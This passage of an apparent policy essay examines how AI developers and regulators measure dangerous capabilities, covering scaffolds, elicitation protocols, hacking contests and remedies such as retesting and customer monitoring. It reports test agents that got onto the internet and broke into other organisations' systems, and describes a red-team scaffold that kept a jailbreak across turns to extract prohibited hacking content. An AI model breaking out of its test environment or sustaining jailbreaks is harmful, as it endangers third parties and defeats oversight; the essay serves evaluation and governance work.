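The case that may lead to formal proceedings concerns tests in the summer of 2026, when agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got onto the internet and broke into other organisations' systems. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that proceedings could open in December or January, though the Commission says it has only sent requests and is assessing the replies. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers tests inside a laboratory, because it exempts research. That dispute should matter less for customers' scaffolds, since customers use models already on the market.

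### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026 and is mostly about disclosure. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they set and assess thresholds, and they must review it at least once a year. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and report serious safety incidents to the state. The law doesn't set a standard for elicitation, require a safety margin, or require developers to retest when a customer builds a better scaffold. It can make a voluntary promise enforceable, because a developer that breaks its own published framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But developers choose what to put in the framework. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to fit the California law and the EU Code,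 and says its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond what the law requires. OpenAI's promise to test with the best available scaffolds is in the Preparedness Framework, so it's unclear whether California could enforce that promise.

### OpenAI's three kinds of claim

Neither the Code nor the California law explains how to choose a scaffold for a particular test. In its May 2026 guidance for outside evaluators, OpenAI bases the choice on what the evaluator wants to claim.

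| Claim | Scaffold OpenAI recommends |
|---|---|
| A model can do a task when someone draws out its best performance | The strongest credible one, with the tools and budget a capable user would reasonably have |
| One model does better than another | The same scaffold for both, or a fixed set chosen in advance |
| A model's safeguards withstand attack | One that carries out the strongest credible attack for the relevant kind of attacker |

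A threshold judgment needs evidence for the first kind of claim. Developers often have evidence for the second kind, such as GPT-5's tie with o3, because running every model in the same scaffold takes few resources and makes the scores comparable.

On the third kind, OpenAI describes a test in which AISI's experts used Codex, a coding agent, to write a custom scaffold for attacking GPT-5.5's safeguards. The scaffold maintained a jailbreak across turns and reused it for different requests. It got prohibited hacking content for all the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. A test with simple prompts could have missed this.

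OpenAI treats avoidable under-elicitation as a measurement failure. It says that if testers have done as much as is feasible and scores are still rising with the budget, they should report the result as a lower bound. This advice is sound, but a score that has stopped rising is not necessarily an upper bound, because the scaffold may be limiting it, for instance if it lacks compaction.

### Is Codex a good enough floor?

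OpenAI asks outside evaluators to run its models at least once in Codex, its coding agent, and not only through a stripped-down interface. The evidence supports this request for ordinary software work, where the leading models do about as well in their developers' products as in other good scaffolds. Codex can also bring out serious hacking ability, as GPT-6 Astra's attacks on a browser and an operating system showed. Testing without Codex could therefore miss abilities that any subscriber can use.

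Codex is much less adequate when the concern is a scaffold built for one dangerous task. GPT-5 did better in ARTEMIS than in Codex on the university network, and GPT-5.6 Sol did far better in Tycho than in OpenAI's own general scaffold on the ARC-AGI-3 games.

OpenAI treats Codex as a minimum and calls for the strongest credible scaffold when the claim is about capability. Evaluators with little time may run only the minimum. OpenAI also says that building a custom scaffold for every task and system is impractical. That is true for a broad comparison of many models, but it is less convincing for a threshold judgment, which concerns a few dangerous skills and usually one new model. For hacking, a developer needs one excellent scaffold, which it can adapt for each release.

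### The UK institute's protocol

Building an excellent scaffold takes skill, and testers can easily fool themselves about whether they have succeeded. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes a checklist that the UK's AI Security Institute wrote to make this work more consistent across its teams. Researchers choose a baseline and a type of analysis, run a pilot study, and guard against test answers leaking into the tuning. They check for gross failures, make sure the model can use its tools properly, and try the prompting methods that might help. They also report failed techniques so colleagues don't repeat them.

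The checklist should remove many avoidable errors. It also asks researchers to consider which attackers could use a technique, because fewer people can use one that needs a large computing budget and expert prompts.

It is good practice to tune a scaffold on some tasks and measure it on others, because using the same tasks for both makes a method look better than it is. In threshold tests, however, testers should tune the scaffold on the dangerous task itself, because an attacker can tune one on a copy of the target. They should still keep the task's solutions out of the scaffold.

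### Palisade's open competitions

A testing team is still limited to its own members' ideas. In *Evaluating AI Cyber Capabilities with Crowdsourced Elicitation* (2025), Petrov and Volkov of Palisade Research tried offering prizes to outsiders instead. Palisade sponsored AI tracks at two capture-the-flag contests that also had human competitors, and anyone could enter an agent. The first contest had about 400 teams and the second about 8,000.

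The best AI entries finished in the top 5% of the first contest and the top 10% of the second. Palisade paid $7,500 in prizes for both contests. Petrov and Volkov used METR's method of comparing tasks by how long they take humans, and found that the agents could reliably solve challenges that took a typical participant an hour or less.

The results show that open contests can attract good agents for very little money. They don't measure an elicitation gap, because entrants could choose their own models as well as scaffolds, and no developer ran its safety-test scaffold on the same challenges. A high rank in a large public contest may also reflect how many casual teams take part.

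Such a contest would be much more informative if the organiser required every entrant to use the same model, published the developer's score on similar practice tasks, and paid for scaffolds that beat that score on new tasks. Suppose a developer has left a margin of 10 points and offers $100,000 to anyone who beats its score by more than that margin. It pays only if its forecast of G was too low, and learning that is probably worth more than the prize. If nobody wins, that is weaker evidence about the forecast, because the best builders may not have entered.

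### What each remedy would have caught

The gaps documented in 2025 and 2026 give a rough test of the possible remedies.

| Remedy | What it could have caught | What it would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Wider margin | The few points that GPT-5.2-Codex may have lacked | Incalmo's gain of 85 points |
| Retesting every six months | GPT-5 in ARTEMIS | XBOW's result, until the next test |
| Retesting when outside scores jump | XBOW's result, soon after it appeared | Scaffolds that their owners keep private |
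| Monitoring customers | The espionage framework around Claude Code | Anyone running an open model privately |
| Bounties | Simple public methods, such as Huang and Yang's loop | Platforms worth more than the prize |
| More access and time for outside testers | Poor use of compaction in Irregular's test | Scaffolds invented later |

Wider margins are the simplest remedy, and they work for small gaps. If the threshold corresponds to a score of 60, widening the margin from 15 points to 30 means that models scoring between 30 and 45 also get the stronger safeguards. Those safeguards hinder harmless users, including security staff whose legitimate requests look like attacks. Anthropic argued against a fixed buffer on the grounds that nobody knew how large it should be, and later evidence mostly supports this. A margin of 5 points is reasonable to cover swapping one general coding agent for another.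 A margin of 85 points would put almost every model over the threshold, so it would no longer help identify the dangerous ones.

**Retesting on a schedule** would have caught ARTEMIS, which appeared about four months after GPT-5, only if the developer had tried ARTEMIS or something like it. Rerunning the old test in the old scaffold will mostly give the old score. The computation can be cheap, and most of the expense is paying skilled people to find, repair and improve new scaffolds. Anthropic objected that testing every three months, as it used to, left too little time to improve the tests, and that objection is fair here too.

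**Retesting when outside scores jump** fits the public cases best of all these remedies, and it puts that effort where it is most likely to matter. A developer could agree in advance to try any public scaffold that beats its own score by a set margin on a relevant task. The margin has to allow for chance. If two equally good scaffolds each solve half of their tasks and their errors are independent, the outside one will appear more than 5 points better about a third of the time on 45 tasks, but only about 6% of the time on 500. Developers can also object that outsiders publish inflated scores and that investigating them would waste weeks. A quick rerun of the outside scaffold would deal with most false alarms, and the Code already provides for lighter tests at chosen trigger points.

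**Monitoring customers' use** can find scaffolds that nobody publishes. A scaffold normally sends the model the results of its earlier commands, so the developer's servers receive evidence of whether an attack is working. The developer can then observe part of G instead of forecasting it. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the AI Office discussed this use of real-world data with signatories in July 2026. But monitoring often finds a problem only after harm has begun. Tools like Incalmo also hide much of the technical work from the developer, because the model only chooses high-level steps. The main objections are privacy and trust. Businesses send developers confidential code, and many will not want the developer to read it. Automated filters that flag only suspicious patterns reduce this problem, but they miss some attacks and flag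 some legitimate security tests.

**Bounties** cost little and attract people the developer would never have thought to hire. The Code lists bug bounties and public leaderboards among its examples of monitoring after release. Bounties are less useful for finding the best private scaffolds, because a company valued at over $1 billion for its hacking platform has little reason to reveal its methods for a prize. Developers can also argue that contests on dangerous tasks spread the winning methods, and that entrants would need a version of the model that doesn't refuse. Both objections are serious, but inviting a limited number of vetted teams and keeping their scaffolds confidential would partly address them. It would also exclude some of the unexpected entrants who make a bounty worthwhile.

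Researchers have written more about **deeper access for outside testers** than about any other remedy. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue that testers miss dangerous abilities when they have little time, information or access to a model's internals. Apollo, a safety research group, and AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access. At the lowest, testers can send the model requests and read its answers, and at the highest, they can also examine its internal workings and train it further. The Code requires developers to give outside testers adequate resources before release, and to give some of them free access afterwards, including to the version with the fewest safeguards.

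Developers have argued against this. The Frontier Model Forum regards outside testing as a complement to internal work, not a replacement, and says few organisations can do it rigorously and securely. Repeating a developer's tests takes time and computation, and may require the developer to share trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues accept that wider access could cause leaks and use up staff time, but think companies can manage both with confidentiality agreements, restricted accounts and supervised document rooms of the kind other industries use.

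For the scaffold problem, time and money probably matter more than access to a model's internals. Two more weeks and a larger token budget would have helped Irregular experiment with compaction on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and granting them puts a developer's secrets at much less risk than granting access to the weights.
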